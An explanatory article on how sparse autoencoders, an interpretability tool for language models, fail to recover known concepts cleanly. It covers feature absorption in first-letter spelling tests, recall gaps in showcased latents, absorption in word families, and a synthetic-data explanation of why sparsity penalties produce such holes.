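# Known concepts that sparse autoencoders failed to recover cleanly

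## What a sparse autoencoder is and how recovery of a concept is measured

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states (lists of numbers) of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. The autoencoder trains without labels on millions or billions of internal states and learns a long list of units, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept, such as Arabic script or a request for something dangerous.

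The dictionary of concepts that a sparse autoencoder learns is appealing largely because it might contain things nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their case for the method on this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, though they grant that simpler tools do better when the concept is known beforehand. Researchers can't check a dictionary for concepts they don't know about, but they can check it, at least approximately, for concepts they already know the model represents. If it misses some of those, it is unclear how far the rest of it can be trusted. A dictionary can miss a concept in several ways, so these need to be defined first.

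### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Tests of sparse autoencoders mostly use activations from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard language-model design) reads from and adds to.

The method assumes that concepts are directions in the space of these vectors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe two concepts present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ as contributing the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$ to the activation, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are fixed directions. A familiar example is that the word vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" land near the vector for "queen". A good deal of evidence supports this hypothesis, but some concepts may need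 a plane or a curved surface instead of a single direction.

A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active concept looks like a faint trace of others. This interference is tolerable when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together. In the smallest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to store five properties in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when all five were usually present, but stored more of them, with some overlap, when they became rare.

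Because of superposition, researchers cannot identify a model's concepts just by examining individual neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 such neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 units, to look for directions that each represent one concept.

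### The equations

Each unit of a sparse autoencoder is a latent. Write $x$ for the activation and $f$ for the list of latent values, which is usually much longer than $x$. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, the encoder turns the activation into latent values and the decoder turns those back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

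Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many values to zero, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. $S(f)$ is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. One dictionary examined in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so about 59 latents are active on a typical token and the rest are zero.

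A latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it fires, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two need not match, so a latent can add exactly the direction for "starts with S" and still fail to fire on some words that start with S.

Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

The older design uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values. L1 is convenient to train with, but it penalizes a latent for firing strongly as well as for firing at all, so latent values are systematically too low. Halving every latent value and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, which is why trainers usually fix the length of the decoder columns.

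In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly at $k$. They scaled this design to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 2.0 stays 2.0. An ordinary ReLU that removed the 0.3 by subtracting 0.5 from every input would also reduce the 2.0 to 1.5. The method penalizes the number of active latents directly. That count has no usable slope for training, so the method substitutes an artificial one for values close to the threshold.

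The loss in all of these variants rewards a small reconstruction error from few active latents and has no term for concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the recovery of a specified structure as a separate outcome that needs its own test in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning a latent to every point in the space, but would reveal no structure.

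### Establishing that a concept is there

To catch a dictionary missing something, researchers need independent evidence that the something was present. Usually they get it from a linear probe, a classifier they train on activations with labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard form,

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where $h$ is the activation and $g$ converts the weighted sum into a prediction. If the probe sorts unseen examples correctly, a direction in the activations carries the label.

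A k-sparse probe is the same classifier restricted to $k$ inputs. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used it on individual neurons, testing over 100 properties in seven models. Applied to latents, a probe with $k=1$ measures how well the best single latent predicts the concept. Gao and colleagues ran this test on 61 labelled datasets, fitting a classifier to each latent and keeping the best. A larger $k$ shows whether the concept is spread across several latents. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" at the start of a word, and the score for "starts with L" jumped when the probe could use two latents instead of one.

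The choice of labelled examples can change what a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. It may pick up anything political, including the names of parties, if the counterexamples are all other people, or it may pick up people in general if the counterexamples are random words. A dictionary could therefore fail a test with badly chosen examples even though it has a good latent for the concept the researcher had in mind.

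A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training pairs had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. When the simplest model started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%.

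Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the same gap in tiny transformers that predict closing brackets. A probe could decode nesting depth from the residual stream (correlation 0.67), yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link back to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points. However, these models have only two layers, and further interventions suggested that the attention step does use the deleted directions, so it would be too strong to call them unused.

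*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) uses a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a large open model from Google. It ranks latents by how closely they align with the probe and again by how much the model relies on them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing latents that ranked high on both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, while removing the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped it in 6%.

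When a probe finds a concept and no latent matches it, the autoencoder may have lost something real, or the probe may have assembled something that the model never treats as a unit. Lamsiyah and colleagues list other reasons a search can fail, including the choice of layer, the training data and errors in the encoder. Probes can also be expected to score higher because, as Peng and colleagues note, a reconstruction carries less information than the original activation, and a probe on the original can use whatever the reconstruction lost. The most informative tests therefore use concepts that the model visibly acts on. Spelling is one, because the model can state a word's first letter when prompted, and none of the autoencoders Chanin and colleagues tried matched a linear probe at identifying that letter.

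### Scoring a latent

To score a latent against labels, treat it as a yes/no classifier. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, counts a latent as saying yes whenever its value is above zero. Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 100 of them starting with S, and a candidate "starts with S" latent behaves like this:

| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
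| Word starts with S | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Word starts with another letter | 10 | 890 | 900 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 70 out of 80, or 0.875. Recall is the share of true cases on which the latent fires: 70 out of 100, or 0.70. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.875 \times 0.70}{0.875 + 0.70} \approx 0.78$$

Plain accuracy would be 96%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a latent that never fired would get 90%.

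Gurnee and colleagues interpret high precision with low recall as a sign that a unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the test was for French. They interpret low precision with high recall as a sign that the unit represents something broader or mixes unrelated things.

AUROC uses the strength of the response instead of a fixed cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the latent in the table always fired at the same strength, its AUROC would be about 0.84. AUROC can make a latent look better than it is when the concept is rare. If the test had 90,000 other words instead of 900 and the latent misfired at the same rate, it would fire wrongly 1,000 times and its precision would fall below 0.07, but its AUROC would still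 be 0.84. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the area under the precision–recall curve because counterexamples heavily outnumber examples of each concept it tests.

### Latent recall and dictionary coverage

Latent recall, the sense of recall used above, is the share of a single concept's true occurrences on which its latent fires. Dictionary coverage is the share of a list of known concepts for which the dictionary has a latent. People easily confuse the two because both describe how much of something was found.

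Suppose one dictionary has a latent for each of the 26 letters, and each latent performs like the one in the table. Its coverage is 100% and its latent recall is 0.70. A second dictionary has perfect latents for 13 letters and none for the rest, so its coverage is 50% and its latent recall is 1.0 for the letters it covers. The first dictionary is a better inventory of the letters, but the second is better for catching every word that starts with S, if S is one of its 13 letters.

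Coverage depends on the score a latent must reach to count. If that score is an F1 of 0.8, the 26-letter dictionary covers nothing, because each of its latents scores 0.78. Coverage also depends on the rule for matching latents to concepts. In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz and Dantas, 2026) found that letting a group of latents stand for one annotated concept consistently beat one-to-one matching. Averages can also hide gaps in coverage. *SynthSAEBench* builds known directions, called true features, into its data. It pairs each latent with the true feature it fits best and averages recall over latents, so the average leaves out any true feature that no latent fits.

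A known concept can go wrong in a dictionary in four ways:

- A hole: the concept's latent fires on most occurrences and stays silent on others that plainly qualify.
- Splitting: several narrower latents divide the concept among them.
- Merging: one latent fires for the concept and for something else, so its firing does not tell them apart.
- Absence: no latent, alone or in a small group, tracks the concept.

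These can occur together, and when one latent fails to fire on an instance of a concept, another latent often fires there instead. Bricken and colleagues found that their main latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that a different Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. The information was still in the dictionary, but someone watching only the main latent would have missed it.

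### Why a latent's best examples do not test recall

Researchers usually name a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. If the top twenty are all harmful requests, they call it the "harmful request" latent. This checks precision, but it misses any harmful requests that left the latent at zero, because researchers read only passages where it fired. The distinction matters in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that classifiers built on latents did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts.

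The precision of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent depended on how strongly it was active. Arabic script made up 81% of all the tokens on which the latent was active, but the share ranged from 25% where it was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. They also measured recall, which they called sensitivity, but gave precision more attention because their main worry was units that mix unrelated concepts. That was a reasonable priority in 2023, when it was still unclear whether clean latents existed at all.

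Automated labelling can make poor recall even harder to notice. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave the explanation "fires on *stop*" a high score because it accounted for nearly every firing, even though the unit has poor recall as a detector of the word "stop".

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text similar to the passages that activate it. They gave a language model passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how often the latent fired on the new text. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a dictionary of about a million, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not seem to be the cause, because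 human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to trigger a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider.

The low rate, 82 out of 1,347 (6%), is not very reassuring because Tian and colleagues had discarded most of the latents they sampled, including rare ones, and their test starts from each latent's own examples. A latent that covers every S-word except "short" would pass unless the language model happened to write "short". To find that omission, someone has to list the S-words without looking at the latent first.

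## The first-letter test and the discovery of feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues made such lists for all 26 letters. In a study first posted in September 2024, they took single tokens consisting of English letters, with or without a leading space, and labelled each with its first letter.

Spelling makes a good test because its labels are unambiguous. Annotators would disagree about whether some borderline requests are harmful, but not about whether "short" starts with S, so when a latent doesn't match a label, the label is not the problem. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, also demonstrably has the concept. It receives each token as a unit, not as a string of letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. After ten worked examples, it names the first letter of both short and long tokens with high accuracy, although it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens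 as they get longer.

### The set-up

Every prompt repeats the template "{token} has the first letter: {capitalized letter}". A prompt might give the answers for "tartan" and "mirth" and then end with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual-stream activation at the token "dog" itself. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and scored both the probes and the latents on the remaining 20%.

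The study used dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. It included all the ones for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a range of L0 values.

To find the latent for a letter, the researchers compared the letter's probe with every latent's encoder direction and took the one with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each letter, one latent, or at most a couple, scored far higher than the rest, and choosing latents by a k-sparse probe with $k=1$ gave nearly identical results. Both findings make it less likely that failures attributed to the dictionary came from picking the wrong latent.

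They also wanted to know which latents the model's answer depends on. For this they inserted the autoencoder into the model, set one latent to zero and watched the output, a procedure called ablation. A reconstruction is never exact, so inserting it would disturb the model even with every latent intact. The researchers therefore added the reconstruction error back in, which leaves the output unchanged until they remove something. They measured the output by

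$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{\ell \neq y} g_\ell$$

where $g_\ell$ is the model's raw score (its logit) for answering with letter $\ell$, and $y$ is the correct letter. If $m$ drops when a latent goes to zero, that latent was helping the model to name the right letter.

### No dictionary matched the probe

None of the dictionaries matched the probe. Those with a low L0 tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall.

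F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these ranges as recommended settings, because the best L0 differs from letter to letter. For rare letters such as Z, the sparsest dictionaries did best. Tuning L0 for one known concept may therefore make the dictionary worse for another, and there is no way to tune it for unknown concepts.

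A latent in these dictionaries is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space. A linear probe also draws a flat boundary, and JumpReLU only shifts the latent's boundary. So wherever a probe can separate the S-words from the rest, a single latent could in principle do so too. If it fails to, the cause has to be what the autoencoder's training rewards.

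### The missing word "short"

In one dictionary, trained on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with several S-words, it fires on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly from the same activation, and the model can spell it, so the first-letter information is present.

Latent 1085 fires on "short". The examples that activate it most strongly are variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so anyone naming it from them would call it the "short" latent and would have no reason to connect it with spelling. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510.

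That sounds negligible, but 1085 also fires about five times as strongly as 6510 does (presumably on other S-words, since 6510 is at zero here). How much a latent adds along the probe direction $p$ is its value times the overlap between its decoder column and $p$. If the columns have equal length, and if we set the usual value of 6510 at 1, the two contributions are

$$\underbrace{1 \times 0.60}_{\text{6510 on other S-words}} \qquad \underbrace{5 \times 0.12}_{\text{1085 on ``short''}}$$

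Both come to 0.6, so the reconstruction of "short" contains about as much "starts with S" as the reconstruction of any other S-word. For "short", however, that component comes from a latent that nobody would think to check.

Two ablations indicate that the model gets the first letter of "short" from latent 1085's small component along the probe direction, and that this component is not just a coincidence of geometry. When Chanin and colleagues set 1085 to zero on "short", $m$ fell by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. They then removed only the probe direction from 1085's contribution and repeated the ablation, and 1085 no longer had any significant effect.

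The paper named this phenomenon feature absorption. The "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" direction, so the general latent does not activate where the specific one does. A sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because the penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two. The result is a hole in the sense defined earlier, but its exceptions follow no rule that a person could state. The general latent represents "starts with S, except in *short* and whichever other words happen to have their own latents", and finding those words requires a search through the S-words.

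An editing experiment in the same study fits this account. The researchers tried to make the model name a wrong letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another letter at its average strength. In the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, so the letter latents do influence the answer. But the effect varied widely around the average, with the answer changing completely for some tokens and not at all for others. This would be expected if a letter's own latent carries the information on most tokens and some other latent carries it on the rest. Chanin and colleagues did not report whether the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones, which would have helped test this explanation.

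### A split that does no harm

A concept can remain easy to find even when no single latent represents it. At layer 0, in a dictionary with an L0 of 105, the upper-case and lower-case L latents described earlier (numbers 7657 and 7112) split "starts with L" by case. A researcher who knows of both latents can combine them, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent would be.

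The two situations look different under k-sparse probing. For L, F1 rose by about 0.08 when the probe could use two latents instead of one, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, which has a single clear latent, each additional latent added less than 0.01.

Absorption doesn't produce a jump of this kind, because each absorbing latent recovers only one word or a few variants of it. Adding the "short" latent to a detector for S-words, for example, recovers "short" and nothing else. The dictionary still contains the information, but to recover every S-word, a researcher might need a separate latent for each absorbed word and would have to know which latents those are. Chanin and colleagues expect the same problem when researchers try to describe a model's computation with a small number of latents, because the number needed may be much larger than it appears.

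### Counting absorption

To find out how common this is, they defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Fit k-sparse probes to the latents with increasing $k$, and keep adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. These are the letter's main latents. This step keeps harmless splits, such as the one for L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, draw 200 at random.
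3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much $m$ would fall if each latent were zero. (The researchers used integrated gradients, an approximation that is cheaper than ablating the latents one at a time.)
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

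Suppose the probe recognizes 95 S-words, the main latents don't activate on 25 of them, and 15 of those 25 have a single dominant latent that passes both thresholds. The absorption rate is 15/95, or about 16%. The main latents also miss the other 10 words, but the rate doesn't count these as absorption, so a low absorption rate doesn't imply good recall.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, which is a reason for caution, but they report that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 works for the F1 step, and any value between 0.5 and 3.0 for the ablation margin. The ablation margin makes the metric strict, whereas the cosine threshold of 0.025 screens out only latents with almost no alignment and was mainly meant to save computing time. In a space of about 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in absolute value, so latent 1085's cosine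 of 0.12 is well beyond chance.

The absorption criterion is probably too strict, because it misses cases where two or more latents absorb a word together and cases where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. Chanin and colleagues therefore regard their rates as a conservative estimate. They also tried a version of $m$ that compares the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter, and the curves had nearly the same shape.

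The metric also stops working after layer 17. Around layer 18, Gemma-2-2B copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it gives its answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's position doesn't affect the answer, whether or not absorption has occurred. The researchers believe absorption continues in these layers, but they can't show with this method that the absorbing latents matter there.

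One way round this is to drop the ablation and measure how much of the probe direction a latent supplies. In the variant that Chanin and colleagues propose, a latent with value $f_i$ and decoder column $d_i$ counts as absorbing if its share of the activation's projection onto the probe exceeds some threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p} > \tau$$

According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues made a change of this kind when they built the first-letter test into SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The newer version works at every layer, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses the absorbed component, which was the most convincing part of the "short" example.

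### Width, sparsity and other models

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of dictionaries on a language model and found absorption in every one. It was more common when dictionaries were wider or sparser. It followed no obvious pattern by layer, and the letters affected varied a great deal from one dictionary to the next.

The trend with width is the more troubling of the two because training a wider dictionary is the natural remedy when a concept is missing. Wider dictionaries have room for more specific latents, which are the ones that absorb. A wider dictionary may therefore gain a latent for "short" that damages the "starts with S" latent a narrower dictionary had got right. Raising L0 reduces absorption but also lowers precision. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting width and L0 is unlikely to solve the problem, and their results contain no evidence against this.

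To check whether absorption was peculiar to Gemma Scope, the researchers trained their own autoencoders on the first eight layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B from Alibaba and Llama 3.2 1B from Meta. These autoencoders used the older design with an L1 penalty, and each was trained on 500 million tokens. For Llama, the researchers also trained TopK autoencoders, which have no sparsity penalty. Absorption appeared in every case. The TopK result matters most because it rules out the explanation that absorption is a side effect of the L1 penalty shrinking latent values. The results establish that absorption occurs outside Gemma Scope, but they cover too few dictionaries, all on small models, to show much about how its rate compares between designs.

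### Known concepts other than spelling

The first-letter test might exaggerate the problem, because few interesting concepts are tied to individual words as strictly as spelling is. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for the word can always stand in for a latent for the letter. But a passage can be about neuroscience without containing any particular term.

Two months before the first-letter study, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had reported a test on concepts of this looser sort in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes. They took four latents that Anthropic had showcased in an earlier study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure, popular tourist attractions and the Golden Gate Bridge. To select examples without looking at the latents, they had a newer Claude model rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000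 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test.

The scoring was lenient because a latent passed if it fired on any token in a snippet. Even so, the three showcased latents did not fire on most of the relevant snippets, including those with high ratings. For example, the brain-science latent did not fire on a passage rated 10 about why nerve fibres fail to regrow through scar tissue, and the tourist-attractions latent did not fire on a snippet rated 9 that described Angkor Wat.

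Other latents in the same dictionaries had better recall than the showcased ones, but often had no name that fit the concept. When the researchers ranked latents by how many of the top-rated snippets each fired in, the showcased ones were in the top 0.1% to 10%, well behind the highest-ranked. For tourist attractions, a latent that responds to the history of such places fired in every snippet rated 9 or above. The researchers couldn't interpret the most responsive latent for transit infrastructure, and the most responsive one for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain.

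The dictionary may not be at fault here. People chose the label "brain sciences" after reading the latent's strongest examples, and the latent may represent something narrower that they failed to put into words. Anthropic leaned partly towards this view and found some support for it. For example, another latent sometimes fired on words close to "brain" where the brain-science latent did not fire. But the researchers could not account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable latents, and they left open whether the dictionary was missing part of what the model represents. They presented all of this as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The first-letter test gives stronger evidence because the probe and the ablation identify which direction is missing from which latent.

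Tian and colleagues avoided the naming problem by having a language model imitate the latent's own examples without being given a name for the latent. In preliminary trials, they also included an automatically written description in the prompt, but this made the generated text less likely to activate the latent, which they attributed to the descriptions being too general. Bad names therefore account for some of what looks like poor recall, but they do not as easily explain the failures that remained in this study.

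Those failures were much rarer than in Anthropic's test, as expected when new text stays close to examples that already work. Across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average latent fired on 92% to 94% of the imitations at a width of 65,000 and on 85% to 87% at a width of one million. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 did better. Both trends held after the researchers controlled for how often each latent fires. Wider dictionaries also did worse in a separate set of smaller dictionaries covering seven designs.

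These trends run in the same direction as those for absorption, but the agreement calls for caution. Tian and colleagues discarded 51% of the sampled latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, including those that needed a long stretch of context to fire, so the averages describe only the latents that remained. The method also shows only that a latent didn't fire, not whether a more specific latent fired in its place, so it can't distinguish absorption from other causes.

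Sensitivity was also hard to predict from the usual measures of a latent's quality. Its correlation was −0.06 with how often the latent fired and 0.24 with the latent's automated interpretability score. Researchers therefore can't pick out unreliable latents by looking for ones that rarely fire, and a good interpretability score is only weak evidence that a latent is reliable.

### Absorption in weekdays, countries and colours

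The most direct extension of the first-letter test is Dalili and Mahdavi's *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They applied the absorption metric to ten families of words, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The general concept is "a weekday" or "a country" instead of a first letter, and the specific latents that might absorb it are those for "Tuesday" or "France". The examples occurred naturally in the Pile, a large text collection, so the result doesn't depend on an artificial spelling prompt.

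They trained dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and reported two scores, both based on contributions to the probe direction rather than ablation. Full absorption, which resembles the original metric, is the share of the probe's correct detections on which all main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the probe direction. Mean absorption also partially counts cases where the main latents fire too weakly and up to three others make up the difference. The table shows their results in percent for dictionaries of 24,576 latents. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, fixes the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

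| Concepts | Score | Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First letters | Mean | TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| First letters | Mean | BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 |
| First letters | Full | TopK | 22.0 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| First letters | Full | BatchTopK | 14.8 | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Families | Mean | TopK | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Families | Mean | BatchTopK | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
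| Families | Full | TopK | 27.1 | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| Families | Full | BatchTopK | 30.0 | 29.6 | 27.2 |

Absorption also occurs outside spelling. On the families, the mean score is around 50% or higher, and in a fifth to nearly a third of cases the main latents did not activate at all. Full absorption sometimes exceeds the mean for first letters because the mean score only counts absorbing latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe, while the threshold for full absorption is 0.025. Dalili and Mahdavi also ran the first-letter test on an existing autoencoder for Mistral-7B, a larger model, and found mean absorption of 66% and full absorption of 17%. Their own design, which gives each unit several directions instead of one, had lower absorption scores on the families.

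Mean absorption rises with L0 in all four rows of the table, the opposite of the trend that Chanin and colleagues found. The difference in scoring can't fully explain this, since full absorption of first letters also rises for BatchTopK. The model and the autoencoder designs also differ, and the results are noisy, with three training runs per setting. For TopK on the families at an L0 of 120, the standard deviation is 18 percentage points. The scores show no steady trend across widths from 12,288 to 49,152. It seems safe to say that absorption occurs throughout this range of settings, but it is less clear which settings make it worse.

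The family scores may also count cases that aren't absorption. The procedure for choosing main latents stops when a further latent adds too little to F1. If a dictionary had a separate latent for each country and none for countries in general, the procedure might accept the first few as main latents and leave out the rest. Every country left out could then register as absorbed, even though this would be splitting, with no general latent to absorb from. The first-letter study did have a general latent, latent 6510, with an obvious gap that readers can inspect. The family scores don't distinguish the two cases. In TopK designs, a latent with a positive input also ends up at zero if enough other latents have larger inputs. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference, and it can keep a general latent from firing even when no specific latent has learned to replace it.

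In a separate experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi looked for general latents that fired on at least half of a family's examples with a precision of at least 0.2. Even by this low standard, three of the ten families had no usable general latent in a BatchTopK dictionary with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 240.

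## Why training for sparsity hides concepts: theory and synthetic data

Nobody has a complete list of the directions a language model uses, so when a latent turns out badly, it is hard to tell whether the model, the text or the autoencoder's training is responsible. Researchers avoid this problem by using synthetic activations. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each one is present, add up the ones that are present, and train an autoencoder on the sums. Because they know every true feature, they can attribute errors in the learned dictionary to the training.

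### Why a hole lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues explained absorption using four true features, which were at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space and each had strength 1. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them perfectly.

The researchers then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was also present, just as "short" only occurs together with "starts with S". Feature 1 still appeared in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 now added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The autoencoder recovered features 2 and 3, which were still independent, as cleanly as before.

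The arithmetic behind this is short. Call the direction of the general feature $p$ (the parent) and that of the specific one $c$ (the child), and suppose that all decoder columns have length 1. There are two ways to reconstruct an input $p + c$ exactly:

| Dictionary | Latents that fire | L1 cost | L0 cost | Error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | one along $p$ at 1, one along $c$ at 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
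| Absorbed | one along $p + c$ at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

When the parent occurs alone, both dictionaries use the latent for $p$ at a cost of 1, so they differ only on inputs that contain the child. If those are 5% of the total, absorption saves on average

$$0.05 \times (2 - 1.41) \approx 0.03 \ \text{(L1)}, \qquad 0.05 \times (2 - 1) = 0.05 \ \text{(L0)},$$

each multiplied by the penalty weight $\lambda$. These are small savings, but they cost nothing in reconstruction, so nothing in the loss opposes them. Nor do they depend on the two strengths being equal. With strengths $a$ and $b$, the L1 comparison is between $a + b$ and $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, or two sides of a right-angled triangle against its hypotenuse.

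A subtraction in the encoder is enough to produce the hole. If the parent latent's encoder row is $p - c$, the latent is 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that the loss falls steadily along a path from the clean dictionary to the absorbed one. Along this path, $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1, the parent's encoder row is $p - \delta c$, and the child's decoder column is $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction stays exact throughout, while the L1 penalty for an input containing both features is $2 - \delta$. Their proof lets the child's column grow longer, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. With columns of length 1, the penalty is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents, however, does not fall until the parent latent reaches zero.

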